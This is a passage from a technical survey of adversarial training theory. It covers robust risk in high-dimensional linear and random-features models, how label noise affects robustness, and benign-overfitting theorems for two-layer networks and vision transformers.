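The bound does not support that inference by itself. An interpolator's robust training loss at ε̄ is ε̄²‖θ̂‖², so ε̄ cancels and the right-hand side is ε_test‖θ̂‖, which shrinks only if ‖θ̂‖ does. In the experiments, the interpolator became more robust as features were added, provided the attack used the matching norm. If training shortens the ℓ2 norm but the test attack is ℓ∞, the corresponding bound grows with √d.

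At the other extreme, training returns all-zero weights once ε reaches ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where the numerator uses the attacker's norm. For the Gaussian example with n/d = 2, this happens at ε ≈ 1.25. Between the extremes, ℓ2 training behaves much like ridge regression, and ℓ∞ training much like the Lasso, which penalises ‖θ‖₁ and sets many weights to zero. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, ℓ∞ training and the Lasso gave almost indistinguishable coefficients.

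The Lasso's guarantee requires a penalty proportional to the noise level, which is usually unknown. ℓ∞ adversarial training has a practical advantage over the Lasso, because Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar guarantee with ε proportional to √(log d/n), whatever the noise level. This budget exceeds ε̄ for large n, so training does not return the interpolator. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) proves bounds with the same property for kernel methods, which fit non-linear functions. Both guarantees cover only unattacked predictions at the training inputs.

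### When more parameters worsen the robust risk

In a linear model the number of weights equals the input dimension, so the two can't vary separately. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, separate them with a random-features model. This is a two-layer network with M hidden units whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training changes only the M output weights. The data still follow a linear rule, with true weights of length 1, and n, d and M grow in proportion.

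The analysis needs two additional steps. First, a small perturbation switches few of the shifted ReLU units on or off, so the network is almost linear over the range of allowed perturbations, and the worst-case loss has nearly the same form as in the linear model. Second, Hassani and Javanmard prove that the hidden features can be replaced by Gaussian ones with the same correlations. Each unit then acts like half of its linear input plus independent noise with a standard deviation of about 0.30. The Gaussian comparison theorem again reduces the problem to five numbers. The predictions closely match the results of gradient descent with d = 100 and n = 300.

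Without an attack, the test error is lowest for an infinitely wide network. Adversarial training can reverse this:

- With three examples per input dimension, no label noise and ε up to 0.5, the robust risk is lowest at a finite width above n and then rises.
- At ε = 0.1 and the noise level of one of their plots, with 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension, the robust risk rises with width over the entire range.
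- At ε = 1 or more, with three examples per dimension, the robust risk is higher at every width than for a model that always predicts zero.

An attack with ε = 1 removes most of the usable signal, which makes the results there less surprising. With noise variance 0.5, the formula of Javanmard and colleagues implies that even with unlimited data, a linear model cannot do better than always predicting zero once ε exceeds about 1.02. The results at ε = 0.1 are better evidence that extra width itself does harm, because a good robust model exists at that value of ε.

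Other theory shows that a network needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly, which seems to favour wide networks. Hassani and Javanmard reply that a robust model need not fit the noise. Their random-features theory does not carry over directly to deep networks, which learn their hidden features. Rice and colleagues found that widening deep networks lowered the best robust test error, but they compared the best checkpoints during training, whereas the theory describes the end of training.

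### How the geometry of data and attack decides the trade-off

Shrinking the weights helps in regression because it makes the predictions less sensitive to changes in the input. It doesn't change a linear classifier's predictions, which depend only on the sign of x·θ, so the classifier's robustness depends on the direction of the weights.

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case in the proportional limit. The inputs are Gaussian, and their features are grouped into blocks, each with its own variance, relevance to the label and exposure to attack. Eight equations determine the errors exactly, and simulations with d = 1,000 agree well with them. The error under attack is the ordinary error plus the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but an attacker can push across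 the decision boundary.

If all features are of one kind, adversarial training does not help when data are plentiful. Tanner and colleagues prove that its errors, with and without an attack, differ from those of ordinary training by at most a constant times d/n. With only one kind of feature, the typical distance from inputs to the decision boundary is the same for every orientation of the boundary, so the most accurate direction is also the most robust.

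With two kinds of feature, the two directions differ. Suppose that x₁ has standard deviation 1, x₂ has standard deviation 0.1, and the label is the sign of x₁ + 10x₂. Both features matter equally for the label, but an ℓ2 attack of 0.1 can shift x₂ by a full standard deviation. Classifiers that use the sign of x₁ + bx₂ have these errors:

| b | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
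| 10 | 0% | 52% |
| 1 | 22% | 28% |
| 0 | 25% | 29% |

The perfectly accurate classifier misclassifies more than half of the attacked inputs. Reducing the weight on x₂ roughly halves that error but greatly lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs.

Tanner and colleagues find the same trade-off when they vary which features the training attack targets. Giving the fragile features more protection during training lowers the boundary error but raises the ordinary error. They prove that, for a sufficiently weak test attack, the boundary error falls by more than the ordinary error rises. Spreading the protection evenly also works well, because an attack of equal size on every feature mainly affects those with low variance. They report similar behaviour on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

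If the attack acts mainly in directions unrelated to the label, a large enough training budget removes the boundary error without reducing accuracy, because the model can stop using those directions. If the attack acts along the true weights, the error under attack is lowest at one intermediate training budget, which we have to find by validation.

These results also limit how far adversarial training can be compared to ridge regression. Even when Tanner and colleagues chose the best ridge penalty for each training budget, the ordinary error depended on the budget. For small budgets, adversarial training resembles adding two penalties, one proportional to the length of the weights and one to its square. The geometry of the training attack determines how that length is measured.

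### Gaussian inputs, exact attacks and the course of training

The exact risk formulas assume Gaussian inputs, or features that behave like Gaussian ones. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) points to evidence that such formulas often describe real datasets, because high-dimensional averages depend little on the exact distribution. Hassani and Javanmard's proof of equivalence requires random first-layer weights, so it does not cover networks that learn their features.

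For linear classifiers, *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) shows that the attack budget ε must also scale with the dimension d at one particular rate, which depends on the norm. At any other rate, the attack becomes either too weak to matter or strong enough to flip every label. A value of ε from these models therefore cannot be compared directly with an image budget such as 8/255.

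The attacker in all of these models can also find the maximum loss exactly or almost exactly, so the models cannot show the effects of an imperfect attack such as sign-PGD.

Most of this theory describes only the weights that minimise the training loss, not how training reaches them. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent itself, for data from one or two Gaussian classes. As d grows, the robust risk over the course of training approaches a fixed curve described by a system of differential equations.

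For squared loss and a single class, Sabelli shows that adversarial training behaves like ordinary least squares with a step size and a ridge penalty that both change during training. When the inputs have equal variance, the average adversarial step multiplies the usual step by 1 + ε√(2/π) · N/√S and adds a ridge penalty of ε² + ε√(2/π) · √S/N. At the lowest robust risk in the example with ε = 0.5, the multiplier is about 1.19 and the penalty about 1.11. With this ratio, the learned weights are the true weights shrunk to 52% of their length, which matches the trade-off curve.

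Sabelli also proves that no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the most robust weights, because under attack the gradients of individual examples do not vanish at those weights. In ordinary least squares without label noise, every example's gradient vanishes at the solution, so a small enough constant step does guarantee steady progress.

Sabelli's analysis uses a new example at every step, so it cannot produce robust overfitting, which develops over repeated passes through the same data.

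## Adversarially trained linear classifiers with wrong labels in the data

A linear classifier with more weights than training examples can usually fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Two results seem to conflict on how this affects robustness. One proves that fitting wrong labels makes any classifier vulnerable, while the other proves that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit them and still have a nearly optimal robust risk. The standard risk is the share of new inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and the robust risk is the share that it gets wrong under at least one perturbation within the attacker's budget.

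### A wrong label close to every new input

The negative result comes from Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?* Suppose that k balls of radius ρ together contain a share c₁ of the data. Each ball contains at least a share c₂/k, and all the inputs in a ball belong to one class. Each training label is wrong with probability ω, independently of the others. If

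n ≥ (k/(ωc₂)) · log(k/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has a robust risk of at least c₁ against an attack of size 2ρ.

The chance that a given ball contains no mislabelled training example is at most exp(−ωc₂n/k), which is at most δ/k for n this large. So every ball contains a mislabelled example with probability at least 1 − δ. Two points in the same ball are at most 2ρ apart, so the attacker can move any new input in a ball onto the mislabelled example, where the classifier gives the wrong answer.

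Very few wrong labels can be enough to make every new input vulnerable. If there are two classes, each filling one ball and making up half the data, then k = 2 and c₁ = c₂ = 1. With 1% of labels wrong and δ = 0.01, about 1,060 training examples are enough, of which only about 11 are mislabelled.

The theorem does not depend on how the classifier was trained, but adversarial training often cannot fit the labels in such data. If two training examples with different labels are less than 2ε apart, some point lies within ε of both. No classifier can give that point both labels, so the robust training error cannot be zero.

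### What networks do with wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data. They took one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, and made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to the pixels. They flipped some of the labels, trained a fully connected network without attacks, and attacked it with an ℓ∞ budget of 64/255. When the pixel noise was small, the network could not fit the flipped labels, and it stayed robust. When the noise had variance 1, the network fitted the flipped labels, and over a range of flip rates its standard test error stayed close to zero while its error under attack jumped.

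In a two-dimensional projection of the network's internal features, most of the successful adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training examples, as the proof would suggest. Far fewer attacks succeeded after 20 iterations, when the network had fitted the correct labels but not the flipped ones, than after 160, when it had fitted both.

Sanyal and colleagues show several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with wrong labels in the published datasets. Ordinary networks fit these labels, whereas networks trained with PGD or TRADES fit none of them. The evidence on adversarially trained networks is less clear than the paper's wording suggests, because the search for mislabelled images relied on inspecting the robust networks' training errors and so would have missed any wrong label that those networks fit.

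A second experiment avoids this problem. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinary network reached 100% training accuracy, while an adversarially trained one, with ε = 0.3, misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 9,000 had random labels. If those labels were drawn evenly from the ten digits, about 8,100 were wrong. The adversarially trained network therefore fitted about 7,100 wrong labels, nearly 90% of the total. This seems inconsistent with the conclusion that robust training ignores label noise.

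Robust networks also fail to fit some correctly labelled but unusual images, which lowers their accuracy. Training a ResNet-50 against an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 lowered its accuracy on unattacked training images from 99.98% to 97.23%, and on unattacked test images from 95.25% to 92.77%. At a budget of 1.0, training accuracy was 86.03% and test accuracy was 81.62%. Sanyal and colleagues found test images that the robust network misclassified and that were nearly identical to training images it had failed to fit. An odd-looking cat and a dog mislabelled "cat" are hard to fit in the same way, but only the odd-looking cat has similar images with the same label in the test set.

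### Two clusters in very high dimension

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) give the positive result in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*. The data form two clusters, one for each label, centred at m and −m. The centres are 2s apart, where s is the length of m. Each input is its cluster's centre plus noise that is independent across coordinates and has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. At most a fraction ω of the labels are wrong, and whether a label is wrong may depend on the input.

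The training algorithm is gradient descent from zero on all n examples at once, with an exponential loss. For an ℓp attack the worst case has a formula, and training minimises the sum over examples of

exp(−y x·θ + ε‖θ‖_q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The theorem holds for a large enough constant C under these conditions:

- The dimension d is at least C·n² log(n/δ) and at least C·n·s².
- The squared separation s² is at least C·log(n/δ) and at least C·ε‖m‖_q.
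- The fraction ω of wrong labels is below 1/C.
- The budget ε is below a fixed constant and below the margin by which a linear classifier can separate the training data.

As training continues, the classifier fits every training label, and for p ≤ 2 its robust risk tends to at most

ω + exp(−C₁ · [(s² − 4ε‖m‖_q)/((C₂ + ε)√d) − ε]²)

For p > 2, the last ε becomes ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p), and for the standard risk it disappears. The formula is meaningful only while the bracket is positive. The ω is unavoidable because a share ω of the test labels is also wrong. For a fixed budget and p ≤ 2, the exponential term goes to zero if s grows faster than d^(1/4), although under the conditions s cannot grow faster than √d.

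With an ℓ2 attack, adversarial training tends towards the same classifier as ordinary training. Gradient descent tends towards the largest-margin classifier on the attacked data, as in the logistic regression of Donhauser and colleagues. An ℓ2 attack reduces the margin of every linear classifier by exactly ε, so the same classifier has the largest margin for every ε, including zero. For p = 2, the theorem therefore shows that ordinary training to convergence is robust on such data.

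The published proof has a gap. It must show that the mislabelled examples never dominate the gradient, but one line of that argument omits a factor of d. With the factor restored, the argument as written works only if ε is below about 1/n. A sharper inequality fixes the line for p ≤ 2, but for p > 2 this fix still requires ε to be below about d^(1/p)/n.

### A separate direction for each wrong label

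The classifier fits wrong labels much as minimum-norm regression fits noise. It adds a multiple of each mislabelled example to its weights, which barely affects its predictions on the other examples because they are nearly perpendicular to the mislabelled one.

Take n = 100 examples, ten of them with wrong labels, in d = 1,000,000 dimensions. The noise has variance 1 in each coordinate, and s = 50. Every example has a squared length of about 1,000,000, while the noise in two different examples has an inner product of only about 1,000. The shared centre contributes another 2,500.

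The largest-margin classifier is a weighted sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label. If we scale it so that every training example scores 1 in favour of its given label, the weights are about 0.84 × 10⁻⁶ for correctly labelled examples and 1.16 × 10⁻⁶ for mislabelled ones. A mislabelled example contributes about 1.16 to its own score, but lowers a new input's score for its true class by only about 0.003. All ten mislabelled examples together lower that score by 0.03, and the ninety correct ones raise it by 0.19. New inputs therefore score 0.16 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0093, so the classifier almost never misclassifies them without an attack.

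An ℓ2 attack lowers the score by ε times the length of the weight vector, which is also 0.0093. Half of the new inputs therefore fail at ε = 0.16/0.0093, or about 17. The failure rate rises abruptly, from about 0.1% at ε = 14 to almost 100% at ε = 20.

The best linear boundary, halfway between the centres, would resist attacks of up to about 50. Most of the shortfall comes from having only 100 examples, because even with no wrong labels, the trained classifier would fail at about 22. The table shows how the threshold depends on the separation, with n, d and the number of wrong labels unchanged.

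| Distance s from centre to midpoint | Error on new inputs without attack | ε at which half of new inputs fail | The same for the best boundary | ε that every training example resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 0.8 | 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 3.1 | 20 | 101 |
| 50 | 0% | 17 | 50 | 107 |
| 100 | 0% | 49 | 100 | 121 |

The last column shows robust overfitting. At s = 50 and ε = 30, the classifier has no robust training error, even on the wrong labels, but its robust test error is close to 100%. A robust classifier exists at that ε, but ℓ2 adversarial training does not find it. Overfitting on these data is benign for the robust risk only when ε is below about 14.

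When n·s² is well below d, the threshold is roughly (1 − 2ω)·s²·√(n/d). A higher dimension makes wrong labels easier to fit in isolation, but it also gives the weights more directions in which to point away from m. With ten million dimensions and the same clusters, the threshold falls from 17 to about 6. This is why the theorem needs the clusters to move apart as d grows. In the regression problems of Hao and Zhang, the true weights keep a bounded length, and fitting the noise greatly increases the robust risk at any fixed ε.

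The formula also shows that the theorem's bound is pessimistic. If we set the constants C₁ and C₂ to 1, the bracket reaches zero at ε ≈ 1.1 in the example, far below 17. Much of the difference comes from a missing factor of √n, since the bound does not improve with more examples.

The same classifier fails against an ℓ∞ attack of about 0.02 per coordinate. If m is spread evenly over the coordinates, each cluster centre is 0.05 from the midpoint in every coordinate. Adversarial training could help here, because an ℓ∞ attack does change which classifier has the largest margin.

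The proof by Chen and colleagues follows the same mechanism through training. Because the examples are nearly perpendicular, the ratio of the losses on any two of them stays below a constant at every step. A small minority of mislabelled examples therefore accounts for at most an eighth of the total loss, so each step still moves the weights towards m.

The simulations used 50 training examples, 10% of them with wrong labels, and d went up to 2,500. When s was d^0.3 or d^0.4, both risks fell steadily towards the optimum of 0.1 as d grew, although the training error was zero. When s was d^0.2, both risks fell at first and then rose. This pattern agrees with the theorem even though d never exceeded n², so the condition on the dimension is probably stricter than necessary. However, the attacks were too weak to show where protection fails. The ℓ2 budget was only 0.1, while the centres are 21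 apart at d = 2,500 and s = d^0.3. By the largest-margin calculation used in the table, half of new inputs in that setting fail only when ε reaches about 5.

### Why both theorems can be true

Both theorems can apply to the same dataset, at different values of ε. In the example with a million dimensions, nearly all of each cluster lies in a ball of radius about 1,002 around its centre, and that ball contains almost none of the other cluster. If we ignore the few stray inputs, the data meet the conditions of Sanyal and colleagues with k = 2, and 100 examples are enough. The theorem then proves vulnerability to an attack of size 2ρ, or about 2,000. This result is uninformative because an attack of size 100 already moves an input from one cluster into the other.

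The harm from wrong labels depends on whether a new input is closer to a mislabelled training example than to the other class. In the example, a new input is about 1,400 from every training example, mislabelled or not, so an attacker gains nothing by moving it towards a mislabelled one. The opposite is true of two flat clusters of radius 1 with centres 10 apart. A good classifier could resist attacks of size up to 4 on these clusters, but once each cluster contains a wrong label, every classifier that fits the labels fails at ε = 2.

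Dimension decides which case applies because it controls how densely the training examples fill the space. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, make this precise. They call the assumptions of the 2020 theorem extremely strong, in particular the requirement that each ball contain a single class, and they remove it. Let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover a region that contains a share c of the data. If

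n ≥ (8N/(cω)) · log(2N/δ)

then every classifier that fits the labels has a robust risk of at least c/4. The price is that N usually grows exponentially with the dimension.

Paleka and Sanyal also prove that this growth is unavoidable without further assumptions. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions and an ℓ2 budget below 1/4, some classifier fits 1.01^d noisy examples with a robust risk that tends to zero. Like the ridge model with spikes in the regression case, it errs only very close to the wrongly labelled examples, and new inputs almost never fall near them. For CIFAR-10 images, 1.01^d is about 19 trillion.

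That construction shows only that a robust interpolator exists. Chen and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds one, but their proof needs d to exceed n², where a linear model can fit each label separately. When d is proportional to n, fitting one label affects the fit to the others, and Donhauser and colleagues found that interpolation can then harm a robust linear classifier even when every label is correct. The artificial MNIST data show the same dependence on dimension. They also consist of two centres plus Gaussian noise, but with 4,000 examples in 784 dimensions, and the network that fitted their flipped labels was not robust.

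### Which case images resemble

Image datasets meet neither set of conditions. With C = 1, the requirement that d exceed n² log n would allow about 30 training images the size of CIFAR-10's, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The covering theorem's conditions are much further from being met. For MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem needs at least 10^784 images. Counting exactly the cubes needed to cover the whole pixel space lowers this to about 10^548, still far more images than any dataset contains.

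Ordinary networks trained on images with *random* wrong labels behave similarly to the negative case. On MNIST, Sanyal and colleagues found that error under attack rose sharply as they randomised more labels, while standard test error grew much more slowly. The density of wrong labels does not explain this. If it did, quadrupling the attack budget would make up for a much lower rate of wrong labels, and how much lower would depend on the dimension of the data. Paleka and Sanyal calculate from results on CIFAR-10 that the images would have to lie on a surface of dimension below 2, which they reject as unrealistic.

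Paleka and Sanyal's alternative explanation is that the shape of the region a network uses to fit a wrong label can make other inputs vulnerable. In their illustrative example, all the data lie on a line in the plane. One classifier fits each wrong label with a tiny interval on the line. Another uses a T-shaped region, whose stem meets the line at the mislabelled point and whose wide head lies just above the line. Both classify almost all new inputs correctly, but with the second, an attacker can push inputs on a long stretch of the line up into the head. A constant number of wrong labels is then enough to make a constant share of inputs vulnerable. They conjecture, but have not proved, that networks with one hidden layer have a bias of this kind, so that a number of examples polynomial in the width and the dimension would guarantee vulnerability.

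Natural labelling mistakes seem to do less harm than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks, without adversarial training, to fit human-relabelled versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in which about 9% and 40% of labels were wrong. On both datasets, the network trained on human mistakes was more robust than one trained on the same rate of random mistakes. On CIFAR-10 it was almost as robust as a network trained on the original labels. The images people mislabelled were also more unusual than average, measured by how much a network's loss on an image increases when the image is left out of training. Mistakes on unusual images lie far from most new inputs, so an attacker can rarely use them. In a simple model, Paleka and Sanyal prove that wrong labels confined to many rare groups can be harmless even when the same rate of evenly spread mistakes is harmful.

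These networks were not adversarially trained, so they provide little evidence about robust overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* nevertheless treats the rise in robust test error that Rice and colleagues measured as confirmation of the theorem on wrong labels. Their result is only loosely related to the theorem, because the theorem applies to any classifier that fits wrong labels, however it was trained, and Rice and colleagues added no wrong labels to their data.

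Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test on images. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to CIFAR-10, kept only the images that were likely under it, and trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on both the filtered and the original data. On the filtered images, overfitting was essentially benign with two classes (airplanes and automobiles), and with all ten classes it was much less severe than on the original data. They take this as partial support for their theorem, with overfitting becoming harmful once the data depart from the mixture model. But the filter also discards unusual images, which people mislabel most often and robust networks struggle to fit, so the filtered data may have contained few wrong labels to overfit. Repeating the training with some of the filtered set's labels flipped at random would separate the two explanations.

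## Two-layer networks and vision transformers that overfit without losing robustness

A linear classifier in very high dimension can fit wrong labels harmlessly because it stores each one in a nearly separate direction. Two theorems extend this result to adversarially trained networks. The first covers two-layer networks trained on data that include some wrong labels, and the second covers a small vision transformer trained on correctly labelled inputs that are mostly noise. Both guarantee low robust risk only for attacks that are small compared with the difference between the classes.

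The first theorem builds on a result about training without attacks. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved that a two-layer network can fit wrong labels and still have nearly the lowest possible standard risk. Their data are noisy clusters centred at m and −m, much like those of Chen and colleagues, with a small share ω of wrong labels. Gradient descent drives the training loss to zero while the standard risk stays below ω + 2exp(−ns⁴/(Cd)), where s is again the length of m and C is a large constant. For Gaussian noise and random label errors, no method can improve on this bound except in the constants. The network can have any width. Its weights move far from their starting values, so the lazy regime does not explain the result.

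### Adding an attack

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, by Wang, Zhang and Arora, adds an ℓ2 attack to this setting. The network has the same form as in the stability bounds for two-layer networks. Training changes only the hidden weights, and the K output weights stay fixed, half at 1/√K and half at −1/√K. The hidden weights start in identical pairs with opposite output weights, so the untrained network outputs zero for every input. No perturbation can change that output, so the first training step uses the original examples. Every later step computes the exact worst perturbation of each of the n examples and takes one gradient step on the logistic loss.

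The theorem assumes the following, for a large enough constant C and a failure probability of at most 2δ:

- The dimension d is at least C·n·s² and, in the relaxed form of the condition, at least C·n² log(n/δ).
- The share ω of wrong labels is at most 1/C. Whether a label is wrong may depend on the input.
- The step size α is at most 1/(Cd²), and the starting weights are smaller still.
- The number of examples n is at least C·log(K/δ).
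- The budget ε is at most s.

It covers smooth and non-smooth activation functions φ. A smooth activation must have a slope between some γ > 0 and 1, and the slope must change at a limited rate. One example is a leaky ReLU (slope 1 for positive inputs and γ for negative ones) with its corner rounded off. For smooth activations, s⁴ must be at least C·d. The non-smooth activations include ReLU and the ordinary leaky ReLU. Networks that use them need at least C·log(n/δ) hidden units, and s² must be at least of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors.

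After enough steps, the network has no robust training error and an arbitrarily small robust training loss, so it fits the wrong labels even under attack. Its standard risk has a bound of the same form as without an attack. If ε is at most s²√(n/d)/C, its robust risk is at most

ω + 2exp(−c · (s²√(n/d)/C − ε)²)

where c depends on the noise distribution. As in the linear theorem, the ω is unavoidable.

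### How large a moderate budget is

The theorem allows much larger budgets in training than in its guarantee for the robust risk. For every ε up to s, training converges and the standard risk stays close to ω. The robust guarantee holds only for ε up to s²√(n/d)/C, which is at most s/C^1.5 because d is at least C·n·s². The proof takes C to be at least 32 times another constant. If C were only 32, the guarantee would cover budgets of at most 0.6% of s.

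No guarantee could reach s. An attack of size s can move both m + ξ and −m + ξ to the point ξ, whatever the noise ξ is. These two inputs have opposite labels, and a classifier gives ξ only one answer, so at least one of the two attacks succeeds. Wang, Zhang and Arora conclude that every classifier has a robust risk of at least one half once ε reaches s. Below s, with Gaussian noise of variance 1 and independent label errors, the robust risk of any classifier is at least

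ω + ½(1 − 2ω) · Φ(−(s − ε))

where Φ is the normal distribution function.

At ε = s, the two results together imply a large robust generalisation gap. The network has no robust training error and a standard risk near ω, but its robust risk is at least 50%. No classifier could get below 50% at this ε, so the gap is not evidence of harmful overfitting. The important open range is between s/C^1.5 and s, where robust classifiers exist but the theorem does not establish whether training finds one. In the linear example with 100 training examples, a million dimensions and s = 50, the trained classifier failed on half of new inputs at ε = 17, while the best boundary would have resisted attacks of up to about 50.

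Wang, Zhang and Arora see no conflict between their theorem and robust overfitting, because the theorem concerns one kind of data and small budgets. They point to experiments in which small budgets prevented robust overfitting. Wei and colleagues found only slight overfitting at a budget of 2/255, which is consistent with this explanation.

The new bound also improves on the linear theorem of Chen and colleagues. It rises with √n, as the threshold of the largest-margin classifier does, whereas theirs does not improve with more data. Wang, Zhang and Arora object that Chen and colleagues never prove that the robust training error is small. This is more a gap in the argument than a reason to doubt the phenomenon, since every training point in the linear example resists attacks of up to 107.

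### From near-perpendicular examples to a robust network

The proof first shows that attacks during training barely change the signal, even though a perturbation of size s along m could erase the difference between the clusters. The network's weights are almost entirely a combination of training examples, and the worst perturbation lies within a distance of 1 of such a combination. These combinations point mostly along noise, so the attack changes an example's inner product with m by only a small fraction of s².

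The next step is to limit the influence of the wrong labels. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to a weight that falls as the network fits it better. As in the linear case, the ratio between any two weights stays below a constant throughout training because the examples are nearly perpendicular. For smooth activations, the constant in the proof is above 7,000, so the proof needs fewer than about one wrong label in 7,000 to ensure that the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. The experiments worked with one wrong label in ten, so the true requirement is probably far milder.

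Wang, Zhang and Arora prove convergence by showing that each step moves the output on every training example towards its given label, under any allowed perturbation. The final loss is therefore at most the average loss over all steps. They bound this average by how far the weights have moved towards a reference network in which every hidden unit points along m or −m. For ReLU networks, this gives a robust training loss after T steps of at most order 1/(s√(αT)). The usual argument, which follows the loss from step to step, fails here because the worst perturbations also change between steps, and the effect of that change grows with the weights, which go to infinity.

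Finally, an attack can change the output by at most ε‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix of hidden weights can stretch an input. On new inputs, the average output in favour of the true class is at least of order s²√(n/d)·‖W‖. Since the noise rarely moves the output far from its average, the robust risk is close to ω whenever that average is much larger than ε‖W‖.

The robust training error reaches zero after a single step, long before the loss is small. In the linear example, a mislabelled training point raises its own score by about 1,000,000 in that step, in arbitrary units, and the other points lower it by about 200,000. With the largest permitted step size, the ReLU bound guarantees a loss of 0.01 in this example only after more than 10¹⁵ steps.

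The first step also shows that the network here differs little from a linear model. With a smoothed leaky ReLU, nearly all hidden units point along a common direction v or its opposite after this step, depending on the sign of their output weight. The network's output is then proportional to φ(v·x) − φ(−v·x), which for this activation is exactly (1 + γ)v·x, a linear function of the input. Wang, Zhang and Arora describe the training dynamics as nearly linear. The theorem therefore covers networks outside the lazy regime, but on data for which a linear classifier would suffice.

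### Simulations with 10% wrong labels

Wang, Zhang and Arora trained a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units on 100 examples with Gaussian noise, 10% of them mislabelled. They trained it for 1,000 steps against a 20-step PGD attack and tested it on 2,000 new examples. In one set of runs they varied s from 4 to 10, d from 500 to 1,500, and ε from 5% to 15% of s, one at a time. The robust training loss went to zero, while the robust test error approached 0.1, the share of wrong labels. The robust test error was higher when s was smaller or when d or ε was larger, as the bound predicts.

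None of these runs meets the theorem's conditions. Even with C = 1, the dimension would have to exceed 50,000 for 100 examples, and the step size of 0.1 is 100,000 times the permitted maximum at d = 1,000. The phenomenon evidently occurs under broader conditions than the theorem assumes. But the attacks were mild, with budgets of at most 0.75. By the largest-margin calculation from the linear case, half of new inputs fail at a budget of about 2.3 when s = 5 and d = 1,000.

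In a second set of runs, they fixed ε at 10% of s and varied s from 1 to 10 and d from 1,000 to 18,000. Standard accuracy broke down once d was of order s⁴, and robust accuracy once d was of order s². The theorem predicts both patterns, but the second is hard to test in this range. By the largest-margin calculation, an attack of size 0.1s defeats half of the new inputs only when d exceeds about 6,400s². The runs reach that point only for s below about 1.7, where the classifier is close to guessing even without an attack. Wang, Zhang and Arora report the same trends on MNIST, although its images do not follow the cluster model.

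### A transformer that must find the signal

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to replace each patch with a weighted average of all patches. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version. Each input has M patches of dimension d. The first patch is one of two perpendicular signal vectors of length s, depending on the label. The others are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, with any component along either signal removed. Every label is correct.

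For each patch, the model compares a d_h-dimensional query vector with the key vectors of all patches and turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1. A value matrix and a fixed output vector then turn the weighted averages into a single score. Full-batch gradient descent trains the query, key and value matrices together. The attacker may move each patch by up to ε in ℓ2 norm.

The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = s/(σ√d), is the length of a signal patch divided by that of a typical noise patch. In the first updates to the value matrix, an example's own noise patches raise its score in proportion to σ²d, while the signal, which about n/2 examples share, raises it in proportion to ns². The ratio of the second contribution to the first is n·SNR², up to a constant. The network mainly learns the signal when n·SNR² is large, but can fit the training set by memorising noise patches when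 it is small.

Zhang and colleagues describe three regimes:

| Budget ε | Required n·SNR² | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to order s/log d_h | At least a constant | Attention learns to favour the signal patch, much as without an attack |
| Larger, up to order s | At least of order 1/(target training loss) | Attention stays near 1/M on every patch, and the model becomes linear |
| s or more | Any | Every classifier has a robust risk of at least 25% |

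In the first two regimes, the robust training loss reaches its target and the robust risk is at most

exp(−C · d·SNR² · (1 − ε/s)²)

The attack matters because attention and the value matrix reinforce each other. Once the value matrix favours the signal, the gradient increases the attention on the signal patch, which speeds up learning of the signal. With a small budget, perturbations change each attention weight by at most a factor of about 1.4, so this feedback continues. With a larger budget, the perturbations cancel the difference between the updates for signal and noise. The value matrix then learns from an unweighted average of all patches, which takes M times as many steps.

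### Where robustness must end

Robustness fails at perturbations well below s, although Zhang and colleagues call their limit of order s almost tight. The two signal vectors are perpendicular, so their midpoint is only 0.71s from each. A perturbation of that size can make the signal patches of both classes identical, so every classifier has a robust risk of at least 50%.

For this transformer the limit can be even lower, because the model ignores the order of the patches. Suppose two inputs have the same noise patches but different signals. In each input, the attacker moves the signal patch halfway to one of the noise patches, and that noise patch halfway to the other class's signal. Both inputs now contain the same patches in a different order, so the model gives them the same score. If the noise patches are short compared with the signal, these moves need a budget of only slightly more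 than 0.5s.

A model with uniform attention is weaker still, since the attacker can shift all M patches in the same harmful direction while only one of them carries the signal. It cannot resist attacks larger than 0.71s/M on both classes. The theorem treats M as a constant, so this factor does not appear in its bound. With 16 patches the limit is 0.044s. The 224-pixel vision transformer that Zhang and colleagues also tested has 196 image patches, which would lower the limit to about 0.004s. Besides speeding up training, attention can therefore make attacks on the other patches almost irrelevant by concentrating on the signal patch.

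### Testing the three regimes

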